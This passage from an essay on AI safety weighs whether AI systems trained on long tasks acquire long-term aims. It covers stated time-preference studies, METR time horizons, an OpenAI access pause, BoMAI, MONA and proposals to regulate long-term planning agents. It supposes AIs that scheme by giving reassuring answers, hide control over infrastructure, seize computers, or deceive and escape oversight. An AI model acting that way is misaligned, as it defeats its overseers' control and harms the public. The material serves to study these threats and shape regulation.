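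All these studies help predict the advice a model will give. If someone asks whether to repair the roof or go on holiday, the model's answer depends on how it weighs now against later, whatever the reason for that weighting. But the studies provide little evidence about whether an AI would seek power to achieve a distant goal. A language model has no use for a hypothetical $1,000, and its choice also reflects what its training text says about interest rates and broken promises. The studies test delays of up to five years, so they don't show how a model would weigh outcomes over the next century. A scheming AI could also give the answers that people find reassuring.

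Another result in *Utility Engineering* bears more directly on control. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. These are also only stated choices, and the paper adds that they don't show present models resisting changes to their values. Stronger evidence would come from an AI that was working on a task, believed nobody was watching, and could sacrifice some performance on it for a benefit after the task had ended.

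### Long tasks and long-term concern

Developers are meanwhile training AIs to work for longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task an AI can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

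These figures do not measure patience. An AI may finish 16 hours of human work much faster than a person would, and it need not care about anything that happens afterward. The table gives examples of how task length and concern for the future can vary independently.

| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the task | Answers a question and is indifferent to what follows | Designs a bridge for a month and is indifferent to whether it stands |
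| Cares about 2100 | Slants a one-minute answer to influence later elections | Designs a bridge and hides a way to control its traffic |

An AI that cares only about its current task has a horizon as long as the task, so a longer task gives it more time to benefit from gaining power. If an AI could gain control of a company's computers in a week, it would have no reason to try under a one-hour objective, but under a one-month objective it could have three weeks to use them.

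OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's training, giving users more control and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An AI can be persistent in this way without caring about the distant future, so the episode is evidence that long tasks are risky even when the AI cares only about finishing them.

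### Do capable planners acquire long-term aims anyway?

Some alignment researchers doubt that anyone can build a capable planner without long-term aims. Even an AI that handles rocks only for short-term purposes has to understand that rocks last. These researchers argue that an AI that is good at getting results must understand lasting resources, obstacles and strategies, and that this understanding works as well over decades as over an hour. Nobody knows how to separate an AI's ability to achieve outcomes from its desire to achieve them, so the first AIs able to think well about the distant future would probably also care about it.

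Capability doesn't logically imply long-term aims, because an agent can understand the future without caring about it. A geologist may be able to describe the coast in 10,000 years and have no wish to change it. An AI could be excellent at making paperclips and still prefer one now to a hundred in an hour. BoMAI is a more exact example. It would learn to perform at least as well as a human mentor and could infer that there is a world outside its room, but it would still count only the rewards of the current episode.

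The sceptics can accept this, because their claim is about which AIs developers are likely to get. People could specify BoMAI's objective exactly, but not the aims that emerge when an AI is trained. Rohin Shah, senior author on the MONA paper, replied to a similar worry in June 2026. He pointed out that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, and said it was more natural to expect AIs that grab short-term reward than ones with ambitious long-term goals.

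Shah's argument seems the better guide to systems trained on short tasks, but it weakens as the tasks get longer. It also depends on developers not selecting for long-term results in some other way, as happened in population-based training. The steering experiment is slight evidence that time preference and planning skill can vary separately, since it tested only one model family's trip plans. Nobody has yet trained a highly capable planner on long projects and then shown how far into the future it cares about outcomes.

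### Restricting long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, who led the work on BoMAI, later proposed that governments restrict long-term planning agents, meaning AIs that choose plans for how well they serve a goal over a long period. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* that he wrote with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, warns that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the chance.

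Testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, because the agent could behave well until it had a real opportunity to act on it. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that governments should not let developers build such agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting, so that regulators would know who could build one.

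A regulator who wanted to ban capable agents with long horizons would have to define both "capable" and "long". In the seizure model, a horizon of two and a half years was enough to make a takeover attractive, and a more capable AI might need only weeks. It would also be hard to know which agents the ban covers. Inspectors can read the discount factor and episode length in a developer's code, but the trained AI may care about a different period. A ban based on the code could miss an AI that was trained on one-hour tasks but has distant aims, and could forbid an AI bridge designer that cares only about its current project.

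*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Inspectors could check these sequences more easily than an agent's aims, for example by counting how many actions it takes before a person reviews its work. The rule would also cover persistent AIs with no distant aims, like those in the upper row of the table above. But it could miss an AI that slants a single answer to influence later elections. The proposal in *Science* is better suited to catching such an AI if regulators can identify its aim.

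Both kinds of rule would affect products that developers already want to sell. More than two years after the article in *Science*, OpenAI was training a model specifically for long-running tasks and managing the danger with tests and monitoring. A ban on training AIs for long-term results could make MONA more attractive to these companies, because an overseer's approval can guide an AI through a long project without rewarding it for the outcome. The companies would still have to pay overseers to judge each step, and might miss discoveries that the overseers couldn't foresee.
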